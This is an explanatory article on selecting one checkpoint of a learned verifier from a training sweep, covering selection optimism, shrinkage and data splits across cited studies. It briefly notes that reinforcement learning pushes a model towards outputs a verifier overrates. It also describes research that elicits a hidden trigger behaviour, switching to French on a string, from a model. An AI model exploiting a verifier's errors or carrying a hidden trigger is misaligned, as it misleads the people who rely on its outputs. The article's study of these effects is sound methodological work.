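# Choosing one checkpoint of a learned verifier from a training sweep

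## Learned verifiers and the choice a training sweep leaves open

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge whether another model's output is correct or acceptable. It takes a question and a proposed answer, and returns either a score, usually between 0 and 1, or a plain accept or reject. Some outputs can be checked without a trained model. The proof assistant Lean can determine whether a formal proof is valid, and a test suite can determine whether a program passes its tests. Developers train verifiers for outputs that no such program can check, such as proofs in ordinary prose, summaries of documents or proposed chemical reactions. Reward models, process reward models, trained judges and hallucination detectors (models that flag invented or unsupported statements) are all learned verifiers. A general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers is not, because nobody trained it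 specifically to grade.

Developers training a verifier usually try several set-ups, repeat them with different random seeds and save the weights along the way. They may end up with a hundred or more slightly different models, from which they must choose one to use. The top score among many models is partly luck, so the obvious rule of choosing the highest-scoring model is worse than it looks. Explaining a better rule requires some terms.

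### From a solution to a score

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built a verifier, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, that reads a school maths problem and a candidate solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how such scores can go wrong. A man cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix at $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for bundling. How much does he save? A model-written solution applied the discount to a single $10, priced the bundle at $8 and concluded that he saves $42. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34. Two verifiers gave this wrong solution scores of 0.999 and 0.0015.

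The first of the two, an outcome reward model, takes in the whole solution and outputs one number. Developers usually train it on labels that depend only on the final answer. These labels are easy to produce because a program can compare answers, but Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning is still labeled "correct".

A process reward model scores each step instead. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of model-written solutions, and trained a verifier to predict after each step whether it was right. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the step probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so a long solution scores lower than a short one whose steps are just as sound. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and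 colleagues (2025) take the minimum over the steps, which would give the ten-step solution a score of 0.98. They found little practical difference between the two rules, but the scores are not on the same scale.

The verifier that produced the 0.0015 is a language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to write a line-by-line check of the solution and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled checks. In its written check of the streaming problem, the verifier recomputed the bundle at $16 and answered "No". This is one example from a paper that proposes the method, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't settle which kind of verifier is better. Lee and colleagues count four types, because outcome and process supervision can each be used with or without a written check. The result also doesn't have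 to be a probability. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof verifier that writes an analysis of the problems it finds and then gives a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1.

### What people do with the score

For each test problem, Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions from a generator, the model that writes the answers, and returned the one their verifier scored highest. This is best-of-N selection with N = 100.

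Shao and colleagues used their verifier during training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each output and shifts towards the kinds of output that earn more. Much of the reward for their proof-writing model came from the verifier's grade for the proof. A verifier error does more harm here than in best-of-N, where it spoils one answer at a time, because training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier overrates.

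The third use is flagging bad outputs in service. Each output arrives alone, with no others to rank it against, so somebody has to set a threshold. *FREA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that decide which machine-proposed chemical reactions to accept. Accepting an infeasible reaction can derail a synthesis plan, and rejecting a feasible one can close off a useful route. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) points out that a hallucination detector from a collapsed training run may flag nothing, which from outside looks the same as if every answer were clean.

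Three measures of verifier quality recur in this literature:

- Accuracy is the share of outputs on which the accept-or-reject verdict matches the true label.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn correct output scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting one half, so that 0.5 is chance.
- Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems on which the highest-scoring of N candidates is correct.

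Best-of-N accuracy is meaningful only alongside the accuracy of a single sample and that of a perfect verifier, because no verifier can pick a correct answer that the generator never wrote. In the school-maths experiments of *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a single sample was right 20.9% of the time, and a perfect verifier choosing among 32 samples reached 77.2%. A real verifier's contribution on that task is how far it raises accuracy from the first figure towards the second.

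A verifier can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a verifier gives every correct solution 0.4 and every wrong one 0.3. Its AUROC is perfect and its best-of-N accuracy is as high as the samples allow, but with a threshold of 0.5 it rejects every solution. Another verifier might give 0.9 to every solution of an easy problem and 0.2 to every solution of a hard one. Its AUROC over the whole collection is well above 0.5, because easy problems have more correct solutions. But it doesn't help best-of-N selection, because all the candidates for any one problem tie.

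Which checkpoint is best depends on how the verifier will be used. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), a paper on training verifiers for computer code, therefore reports two numbers. One is how often the verifier picks the best program from a short list, a proxy for best-of-N. The other is how well it reproduces the full ranking, a proxy for usefulness in reinforcement learning. The paper calls both proxies imperfect. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a search for olympiad proofs that stops when the verifier accepts one. The three checkpoints it compares as proof verifiers differ mainly in how selective they are, and for deciding when to stop, the balance between false accepts and false rejects mattered more than accuracy.

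### Recipes, runs and checkpoints

Choi and colleagues describe a sweep in terms of recipes, runs and checkpoints. A recipe is everything that determines a training run except chance: the base model, the training data, the procedure and its settings, and the software. Changing only the training data therefore still changes the recipe. A run is one execution of a recipe with one random seed, the number that sets the random choices, such as the initial values of newly added weights and the order of the training examples. A checkpoint is the model's weights saved at one point in a run.

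A modest sweep of three recipes, five seeds per recipe and ten saved checkpoints per run produces 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 candidates. These candidates are far from independent, because they come from only fifteen runs. The ten checkpoints within a run share a seed and a data order, so neighbouring checkpoints often behave almost alike. A comparison of recipes is based on only five runs of each.

Real sweeps often include many recipes but few runs of each. For one comparison, Yu and colleagues trained seven verifiers from a common starting point, all with seed 42. They varied which artificially generated "bad" reactions went into the training data and how often training drew on each kind. With only one run per recipe, this design can show that the seven checkpoints differ, but not whether the recipes differ or whether another seed would change the order.

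Choi and colleagues treat a run as producing a single checkpoint, but a sweep may save ten per run. To get five scores from five runs, someone must first choose which checkpoint represents each run, such as the last one.

### Which recipe to repeat, and which checkpoint to use

People can use a training sweep to choose which recipe to run again and which saved checkpoint to use, but they often merge these two decisions.

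An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the candidates are the last checkpoint from each run, each scored on so many new examples that measurement error is negligible.

| | Five runs | Mean over seeds | Worst seed | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 0.91, 0.90, 0.90, 0.89, 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.157 |
| Recipe B | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.007 |

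Someone who needs one verifier today and will never retrain it should take the 0.91 checkpoint from recipe A. The failed run at 0.55 produced a different set of weights, so it doesn't affect that checkpoint. Someone who expects to retrain every month, with no one checking each result, should prefer recipe B, because one in five runs of recipe A came out nearly useless. The mean, the worst seed and the seed spread (the standard deviation across runs) describe what another run of a recipe is likely to give, while a score on new examples describes a particular checkpoint.

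The recipe question matters in practice because, as Choi and colleagues note, a fine-tuning service runs the same procedure on each customer's data, and an organisation may retrain whenever new data come in. By the strict definition, new data make a new recipe, so even in these cases the record of earlier runs is only a guide. Their advice also keeps the two questions separate. A service can make several runs, deliver the best one, and use data that weren't involved in choosing it to confirm that it meets the customer's requirement. This check protects the customer who receives the model, but it doesn't measure how many of the other runs failed.

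Readers can easily mistake a training recipe's published score for that of the released checkpoint. *ConvMemory v2* (2026) presents a reranker, which reorders retrieved records by relevance and is closely related to a verifier. Its headline score of 0.6560 is an estimate over five seeds, but nobody saved the checkpoints from those runs. The file available for download comes from a later run of the same recipe with seed 7. According to the documentation, the headline score describes the method, and users of the file should expect a score close to it but not identical.

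### Training data, selection set and final test set

Labelled examples serve three purposes. The training data fit the weights. The selection set ranks the candidates and is also used to settle anything else that depends on scores, such as the threshold for flagging. The final test set is used only to measure the chosen checkpoint, after every choice has been made.

*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) uses a simple version of this arrangement for a maths verifier. The training data come from 97.5% of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The other 2.5% are used for validation, with four model-written responses to each question, and the reported results come from MATH500, a separate set of 500 problems. The validation set has about 190 questions, so a gap of one percentage point in best-of-N accuracy between two checkpoints would amount to about two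 questions.

All responses to a question must be on the same side of the split, because they share most of what makes them easy or hard to judge. Partly for this reason, Venkatkrishna and colleagues keep the programming problems in their training and evaluation sets entirely separate. A separate decision is whether the held-back questions should also come from different source families, such as other datasets or generators.

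Cross-validation, in which the same examples take turns at fitting and selecting, fits this scheme less neatly because it selects a training setting rather than a trained checkpoint. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses it to choose the strength of a weight penalty for a hallucination detector. Each of five rounds fits the detector on 1,008 examples and scores it on the other 252. *HalluSAE* then refits the detector with the best setting on all 1,260 examples and evaluates it on a test set of 360. The refitting matters little here because the detector is a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose fitting problem has essentially one solution. Refitting a neural verifier would be a new training run with its own random variation, and the scores used for selection would belong to other checkpoints.

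The final test set is no longer a true test once its results influence the choice of checkpoint. In an example from outside verification, *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) reports a shipped checkpoint alongside runs from three other seeds. The shipped checkpoint scored lowest of the four on the deployment test, at 0.2035 against 0.2065 for the best. The developers shipped it anyway and reported the shortfall, reasoning that swapping after a look at the test numbers "would be selecting on test". The run with the best test score had also scored slightly higher than the shipped one on the validation data, 0.21377 against 0.21359. The developers could legitimately have picked that run by taking the highest validation score among all four seeds, if they had adopted that rule before anyone looked at the test results.

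## Why the highest score in a sweep overstates the checkpoint that earned it

A checkpoint's score on a selection set depends on how good the checkpoint is and on which examples happen to be in the set. If the checkpoint was named in advance, the luck of the examples is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. But the top scorer in a sweep is chosen for its high score, which may be partly due to good luck. Its score is therefore too high on average, even when every label is right and nobody has made a mistake. Selection optimism is the average gap between the chosen checkpoint's score on the selection set and its expected score on new examples.

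### The size of the excess

Suppose 20 checkpoints each judge 80% of outputs correctly in the long run, and a developer scores each on 400 labelled outputs. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points, so about two thirds of the scores will fall between 78% and 82%. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score will therefore be about 80 + 1.87 × 2 = 83.7%, but the checkpoint that earned it will still judge about 80% of new outputs correctly.

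| Equally good, independent candidates | Expected maximum, in standard errors above the mean | Score the winner shows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 81.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 83.7% |
| 80 | 2.43 | 84.9% |
| 150 | 2.65 | 85.3% |

The amount by which the highest score overstates its checkpoint grows slowly once the sweep is large. Going from 20 candidates to 150 adds 1.6 points. This excess is proportional to the standard error, so halving the excess takes four times as many labelled examples.

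These figures assume that the checkpoints' errors are independent, but they are correlated because all the checkpoints are scored on the same examples and many tend to get the same hard ones wrong. Each checkpoint's noise therefore has a part common to all of them and a separate part of its own. If the noise in any two scores has correlation ρ, the common part accounts for a share ρ of the variance and the separate part for 1 − ρ. The common part moves all 20 scores up or down together, so it can't affect which one wins. Only the separate parts can affect that, and their standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times that of the total noise. At ρ = 0.75 this factor is one half, so the excess falls from 3.7 points to 1.9 and the winner scores about 81.9%.

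With a correlation of 0.75, two checkpoints that are each right 80% of the time would differ, one right and the other wrong, on 8% of the examples, or 32 out of 400. Independent checkpoints would differ on 128. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run may differ on fewer than 32, and checkpoints from different recipes may differ on more.

Shared questions, by contrast, increase the selection optimism because they make the score noisier. A verifier that misjudges one response to a question is more likely to misjudge another. If 400 examples are four responses to each of 100 questions, and the verifier's errors on two responses to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The standard error then rises from 2 points to about 3.2.

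### How much of a lead to believe

In the example so far the checkpoints were equally good, so the whole lead was luck. Usually they differ somewhat. Suppose their true quality varies around the sweep's average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances are 1 and 4, so true differences account for one fifth of the variation in the measured scores. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a checkpoint's true lead is one fifth of its measured lead. A checkpoint that scores 5 points above the average is probably better by about 1 point. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage:

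expected true lead = measured lead × (variance of true quality) / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

The variance of true quality is unknown, but the sweep gives a rough estimate of it. The variance of the measured scores is the variance of true quality plus the noise variance, so subtracting the noise variance, which follows from the size of the selection set, leaves the part due to real differences. If little or nothing is left, the sweep contains no good evidence that its checkpoints differ. When all checkpoints are scored on the same examples, they share some of the noise, and only the part specific to each checkpoint belongs in the formula. At ρ = 0.75, that part has a variance of 1 instead of 4, and the expected true lead is 2.5 of the 5 points measured.

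The formula doesn't include the number of candidates, so a larger sweep produces larger measured leads, but the same fraction of each is real. With 20 candidates and the original figures, the top scorer's measured lead averages 1.87 × √5, or 4.2 points, of which about 0.8 is real. Choosing the top scorer therefore gains about 0.8 points on average over choosing at random.

### When the top scorer is still the best guess

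If all the checkpoints' scores are equally noisy, and nothing known beforehand makes one checkpoint more promising than another, correcting for the noise shrinks every lead by the same fraction and leaves the order unchanged. The top scorer is still the best single guess. Only its reported score is wrong, and a final test set can correct that. This is the most favorable case for choosing the top scorer, and it may be close to the truth for similar checkpoints scored on the same examples.

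Choosing the highest score can select the wrong checkpoint when some scores are noisier than others. In the same sweep, the average score is 80% and true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose one checkpoint scores 84% on 400 examples, where the standard error is 2 points, and another scores 85% on 100 examples, where it is 4 points. The expected true lead over the average is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 points for the first and 5 × 1/17 = 0.3 points for the second, so the checkpoint with the lower score is probably better.

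Seed spread similarly distorts a choice between recipes. Each run is a noisy measurement of its recipe's mean score, which is what matters when choosing a recipe to run again. Suppose an erratic recipe averages 80% with a seed spread of 3 points, a steady one averages 81% with a spread of 1 point, and each gets five runs. The best run of the erratic recipe will score about 80 + 1.16 × 3 = 83.5%, and the best run of the steady recipe about 82.2%. Choosing by the best run therefore usually picks the erratic recipe, although the next run of the steady one will score a point higher on average. It also favours whichever recipe had more runs, because each run is another chance at a high score.

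If measurement error is small, an erratic recipe's best checkpoint, such as recipe A's 0.91 checkpoint, may still be the right one to use. The recipes' mean scores are a better guide to which recipe to repeat, though a mean can hide a failed run.

An estimate of a checkpoint's true score should also take into account how other runs of its recipe scored. If one checkpoint scores 86% and the other four runs of its recipe score around 79%, the estimate should shrink from 86% towards 79%, not towards the average of the whole sweep.

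### Where the idea comes from

Choosing among models can overfit the data used for choosing, just as training can overfit the training data, and this biases the reported performance upward. The usual reference in machine learning is a 2010 paper by Cawley and Talbot, *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. Varma and Simon had described a version of the problem for cross-validation in 2006. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call the upward bias "same-item optimism".

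Economists and statisticians also call this overstatement the winner's curse. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) uses that name and cites Cawley and Talbot for the remedy, which is to choose and evaluate on different samples. Because the researchers compared many prediction pipelines, they scored each selected pipeline on data they had not used to select it. They also developed everything on 2,121 of their 4,242 cases and plan to run the finished procedure once on the other half after peer review, when they can no longer adjust anything.

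Separate samples protect readers only if readers can see how many candidates were tested. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many private variants there and published only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high, and readers couldn't tell from the public ranking.

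### What happens in trained classifiers

The most detailed measurements come from anomaly detectors, which, like verifiers, are trained models that return a score and are commonly judged by AUROC. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) audited a benchmark of 12 detectors that learn from normal graphs, such as the structures of ordinary molecules, to spot unusual ones. The benchmark's code kept the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the test set. Across nine datasets, this raised the average AUROC by 5.12 points over taking the last checkpoint of the same run.

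Lu and Yan measured how much of such a gain was real by randomly splitting the test graphs of eight datasets into two halves, 200 times. The checkpoint chosen on one half beat the last checkpoint by 6.50 points on that same half, but by only 2.86 points on the other half. The difference of 3.64 points, a little over half of the apparent gain, is selection optimism. The remaining 2.86 points are a real benefit of having labels to choose with.

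They also shuffled the test labels at random, so that no checkpoint could be better than any other. The highest-scoring checkpoint still beat the last one by 3.80 points by chance alone, compared with 5.32 under the real labels. The 3.80 is an upper limit on the chance gain under the benchmark's own rule, because that rule could stop early, whereas this search covered every recorded checkpoint.

Lu and Yan also tested whether the best stopping point in one run works in another. They took the epoch (one pass through the training data) that scored best under one seed and evaluated the checkpoint from the same epoch under a different seed. On average, this kept 2.55 points of the 5.32-point gain over the last checkpoint, but the detectors differed widely. InfoGraph-OCSVM kept 6.34 of its 7.04 points, so stopping earlier seems to suit that recipe in general. For SIGNET and GOOD-D, the same epoch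 under the new seed scored below the last checkpoint, by 2.69 and 0.83 points. The test doesn't show whether the lost gain was measurement luck or a real advantage confined to one run.

Choosing among seeds also inflates scores. Reporting the best of three seeds instead of their mean, using the last checkpoint each time, added 2.57 points. This is close to the expected increase of 2.3 points, which is 0.85 times the average seed spread of 2.70. Unlike differences due to luck in the test examples, some of this difference is real, since the best of three trained models may well be better than the other two. The best score is still the wrong one to publish for the detector, because most people who train it will get a lower score. The increase is also large for this benchmark, where the two leading detectors, CVTGAD and SIGNET, were 0.3 points apart when scored at their last checkpoints.

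One result from the audit supports the ordinary practice. On the benchmark's tuned settings, CVTGAD and SIGNET took the top two places, in either order, under every checkpoint rule that Lu and Yan tried. Selection optimism had raised every method's score, but it had raised the top methods' scores by similar amounts. Lower in the table, the ranking depended on the rule.

Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, varied the number of candidate checkpoints for classifiers that predict a person's emotion from brain recordings made while the person watches film clips. For one type of network, choosing from 80 checkpoints instead of 5 in the same run raised the score on the clips used for choosing by 6.24 points. The score on other clips from the same session changed by −1.24 points (interval −2.67 to 0.26), so the wider search produced no measurable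 improvement on them. Each set of clips contained only three. The recordings were split into many short windows for scoring, but windows from one clip are no more independent than four responses to one question.

In a second experiment by the same group, however, which used separate recording sessions for training and for choosing, the same type of network kept a good part of its gain on clips that hadn't influenced the choice: 4.47 of 8.06 points on one dataset, 4.27 of 7.95 on another and 2.75 of 9.08 on a third. One possible explanation, based on shrinkage, is that the checkpoints differed more in true quality when the session was new. The two experiments also differed in the amount of training data and the make-up of the pools, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, gains from a wider search are not always due to luck.

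There is less evidence from judges of model output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared prompts rather than trained checkpoints, for a language model that checks AI-written clinical notes, but the selection problem is the same. An automatic search accepted new prompts based on their results on 20 consultations, where scores rose by five to seven points. The improvement disappeared on 47 held-out consultations. In the final, confirmatory search, the held-out changes were −2.3 and +0.4 points for the two judges, neither distinguishable from zero. The winning prompt from an earlier search was issued before anyone noticed the problem, and it later raised false alarms on 21.9% of new data. The paper also recommends keeping all test pairs from one consultation on the same side of the split.

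### Small benchmarks for reasoning models

Language-model research shows the same effect on a larger scale. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on the same maths questions, without retraining them and changing only the seed that controls how a model samples its answers. The standard deviation between repeats ranged from 5 to 15 points. It was largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, competitions with 30 and 40 questions, where a single question is worth about three points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, reporting the best of five evaluations of an unchanged model would on average overstate its mean score by nearly 6 points.

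They then retested published models under one set-up, averaging ten repeats on the small benchmarks. Several developers had applied reinforcement learning to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10–15%, but on retesting their three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none significantly better than the original. Only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, improved robustly across the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning did produce significant gains when it started from base models that had not already learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The retest can't show that the original developers picked their best runs, because noise this large could have misled them even if they hadn't.

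Averaging over ten repeats removes most of the noise from sampling answers, but a developer who keeps tuning against the same 30 questions can still overfit them. Hochlehnert and colleagues looked for this using the following year's competition. Two of the models, II-Thought and FastCuRL, had improved on AIME 2024, but their gains did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025.

Later work has found the same issue in results on individual problems. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an untrained copy of a model twice on 200 maths problems, taking one answer per problem each time. The model appeared to have learned six problems and forgotten nine. Estimating each problem's success rate from 128 samples reduced these counts to none learned and one forgotten.

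A harder test in the same paper shows how selection optimism can affect the choice of a threshold. The untrained model had failed 25 competition problems in all 128 attempts. On a second evaluation it solved seven of them, each with one lucky sample. Requiring two correct samples removed all seven, but the apparent false-alarm rate of zero was measured on the same cases that the threshold was chosen to remove. Over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the false-alarm rate was 5.8%. A developer makes much the same mistake by setting a verifier's threshold on the selection set and then reporting its error rate on that set.

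*One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review from August 2026, still describes the reasoning scores of small models as fragile. It advises readers to check how many seeds a score is based on before relying on it.

### A case with no visible inflation

Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score on the same data sometimes does no visible harm. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train small add-on modules that get a language model to describe a hidden behaviour it has acquired, such as switching to French when a certain string appears. They compared eight checkpoints from each run, scoring each by the share of 100 prompts on which at least one of five answers described the behaviour. To check whether choosing on those prompts had inflated the results, they used the same kind of test as Lu and Yan. They split the prompts in half at random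 200 times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. In every setting, the average held-out score was within 0.003 of the published one.

The optimism here is likely to be small because there are only eight checkpoints, and checkpoints from one run tend to make the same errors. Some also seem to have been clearly better than others. In one setting a single checkpoint won 156 of the 200 splits, and it scored 99 out of 100 on the full set of prompts, which leaves hardly any room for inflation. When true differences are large compared with the noise, luck has little influence on the choice, because the same candidate wins whichever examples the developer uses. Lu and Yan's detectors, by contrast, had many checkpoints and, on one dataset, only 40 graphs in the half used for scoring.

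Arithmetic may also explain part of the close match. Suppose a checkpoint that would get 85% on new prompts happens to get 90 of these 100 right. Its average score over many random halves will be 90%, because the halves come from the same 100 prompts. So if one checkpoint wins nearly every split, its held-out average must be close to its full score, even if luck raised that score. Random splits can reveal whether the choice depended on which half of the prompts the developer looked at, but new prompts are needed to tell whether the chosen checkpoint was lucky on the whole set.

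## Choosing a checkpoint within a single run

A developer can avoid selection optimism among the checkpoints of one run by deciding before training which one to keep, such as the last or the one from a certain step. Luck in the selection examples then can't influence the choice, but an earlier checkpoint may have been better. A selection set is useful here only if scores on it can reliably identify that better checkpoint, and in the best study of fine-tuned language models they mostly couldn't.

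### The options and their costs

Keeping the last checkpoint requires no labels and no scoring. It makes most sense when the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, falls towards zero during the run, because the late checkpoints then differ little. It is riskier when training goes on long enough for the model to start memorising its examples.

A second rule is to choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the average of −log p over the selection set, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A third is to choose the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. Both rules require running every checkpoint on labelled examples. If the verifier outputs a single number, one pass gives both loss and accuracy. If it writes out its checks, measuring accuracy takes much more compute. For example, running ten checkpoints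 on 400 outputs, with 32 written checks per output, means generating 128,000 checks.

Accuracy and loss can rank checkpoints differently. Suppose a checkpoint judges 90 of 100 outputs correctly, always with 90% confidence, for a loss of 0.325. A later checkpoint judges 92 correctly, always with 99% confidence. Its loss is higher, at 0.378, because each of its eight mistakes adds twice as much loss as a mistake at 90% confidence. The accuracy rule therefore selects the later checkpoint, and the loss rule selects the earlier one.

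A selection score can also measure a different task from the one the verifier will be used for. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge whether a piece of evidence could change a rule-based decision. They select a checkpoint using pairs of cases, one from before an edit to the evidence and one from after. In use, the model sees only the original case, so the checkpoint that scores highest on pairs may not be the best one for the task.

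The fourth option is to average the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints. This takes no labels and almost no computation, but it produces a new model that nobody has scored yet.

### Sixty fine-tuning runs and three questions

Chang and colleagues compared the first three rules on 60 runs of 19 recipes. They fine-tuned language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 2,700 maths examples and saved the weights every 25 steps, so each run had 10 to 31 checkpoints. They tested the chosen checkpoints on separate questions. A good choice seemed to offer some gain, since the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points in the wider set of 75 runs used for most of their analyses.

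The study tests three things that are easy to confuse: whether a larger selection set leads to better choices, whether choosing by accuracy beats choosing by loss, and whether either rule beats keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by accuracy could beat choosing by loss without beating the last checkpoint, because choosing by loss may itself be worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

The comparison also included a rule that uses unlabeled questions. It finds the most common answer to each question among the run's checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. The table shows differences in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

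| Rule | Selection set of about 310 examples instead of 32 | Compared with lowest loss | Compared with last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Most agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Lowest loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

Choosing by accuracy beat choosing by loss because the loss rule picked checkpoints that were worse than the last one. Similarly, a larger selection set helped the accuracy rule only by bringing it level with the last checkpoint. With 32 examples, the rule averaged 0.31 points below that checkpoint (interval −0.71 to 0.06).

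For runs like these, the interval makes it unlikely that the accuracy rule beats the last checkpoint by more than about a third of a point on average. The interval also includes zero, though this doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The accuracy rule did better than the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 recipes and worse in 10.

Chang and colleagues also applied Lu and Yan's split-half test to the test questions of the 75 runs. The most accurate checkpoint on one half beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 points on the other. Almost all of the apparent gain therefore came from scoring the checkpoint on the same questions used to choose it, compared with a little over half for the anomaly detectors.

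They repeated the comparison on 12 new runs trained on commonsense questions, using a procedure fixed in advance. This time they also chose every checkpoint before scoring the 4,000 test questions. Increasing the selection set from 32 questions to 1,024 improved the accuracy rule by 0.87 points, and it then beat the loss rule by 1.05 points. Its gain over the last checkpoint was 0.09 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

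A third analysis leaves more room for a gain from choosing a checkpoint. It used 12 of the existing maths runs and a new selection set of 1,024 distinct questions. The accuracy rule beat the last checkpoint by 0.35 points, but the interval ran from −0.36 to 1.34, so a worthwhile gain remains possible. It also beat the loss rule by 0.45 points, but that difference was uncertain in these runs too.

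These models all answer questions, and none is a verifier. The runs were also short, and the learning rate fell steadily throughout, which favours the last checkpoint. A run with a constant learning rate could end on a worse checkpoint.

The loss rule's poor performance is the result least likely to carry over to every verifier. A language model's loss measures the probability it assigns to the words of a reference solution, while its accuracy depends on the answer it generates. A verifier that outputs one probability doesn't have this gap, because its loss is computed from the same number that people will use. Chang and colleagues cite *Don't Stop Me Now* (Apicella and colleagues, 2026), in which evidence from smaller classifiers favours choosing by loss. Verifiers that write out their checks are closer to the models in the fine-tuning study.

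### Averaging weights and reading the training log

We can justify averaging by treating each checkpoint's weights as a central path plus random noise. If the noise in N checkpoints is independent, averaging them divides its variance by N. Neighbouring checkpoints share much of their noise, so the benefit is usually smaller. If the noise in any two checkpoints has a correlation of 0.75, averaging four removes 19% of the variance, compared with 75% if the noise were independent.

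Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, averaged the latest four checkpoints at each evaluation while pretraining a language model with 16.3 billion parameters. They used Kendall's τ to measure how steadily scores rose during training. It is 1 if every later checkpoint beats every earlier one and about 0 if the order is random. Averaging raised τ on 13 of 14 benchmarks. On the reading test RACE it rose from 0.237 to 0.745, but on the school-maths test GSM8K it rose only from 0.332 to 0.343, and on the knowledge test MMLU it fell from 0.248 to 0.200. A smoother curve makes the exact stopping step matter less, but it doesn't show that the averaged model is more accurate than the last checkpoint. The results also may not carry over to fine-tuning a verifier, which is very different from pretraining a language model.

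Developers with no labelled examples to spare can also choose a checkpoint using the training log. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that learn maths by reinforcement learning. For each checkpoint, the method takes the training questions from the preceding 100 steps and ranks them by how improbable the model's answers were according to its own probabilities. It then averages the model's rewards on the most uncertain few percent and selects the checkpoint with the highest average. The idea is that success on hard questions is a better sign of general ability than success on easy ones.

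They tried this on three models of up to a billion parameters, with three seeds and ten checkpoints per run. For models trained on GSM8K, the method beat the last checkpoint in eight of 12 comparisons across four benchmarks and did worse in the other four. Most of the differences were smaller than the spread between seeds. Its clearest success was with Falcon3-1B on the MATH-500 problems, where it scored 20.2% against 17.5% for the last checkpoint, but the same model dropped from 4.8% to 3.8% on Minerva, a set of university-level problems. Choosing by reward on a separate validation set beat the last checkpoint in only six of the 12 comparisons, which is consistent with the fine-tuning study. Training a verifier by reinforcement learning produces the same kind of log, so its developers could try the method with almost no extra work.

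### Checkpoints of seven chemistry verifiers

For verifiers, the most direct evidence comes from FREA, a benchmark of 751 chemical reactions that chemists labelled as feasible or infeasible. Yu and colleagues trained seven verifiers on different artificial "bad" reactions and scored 129 saved checkpoints on 10,000 held-out pairs of real and artificial reactions, of the same kinds as the training data. After step 5,000, between 38.9% and 75.0% of each verifier's checkpoints scored within the 95% confidence interval of its best checkpoint.

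So even 10,000 pairs are not enough to identify a single best checkpoint by this standard. But the standard is loose. All the checkpoints scored the same pairs, so comparing two checkpoints pair by pair could separate some that the interval does not.

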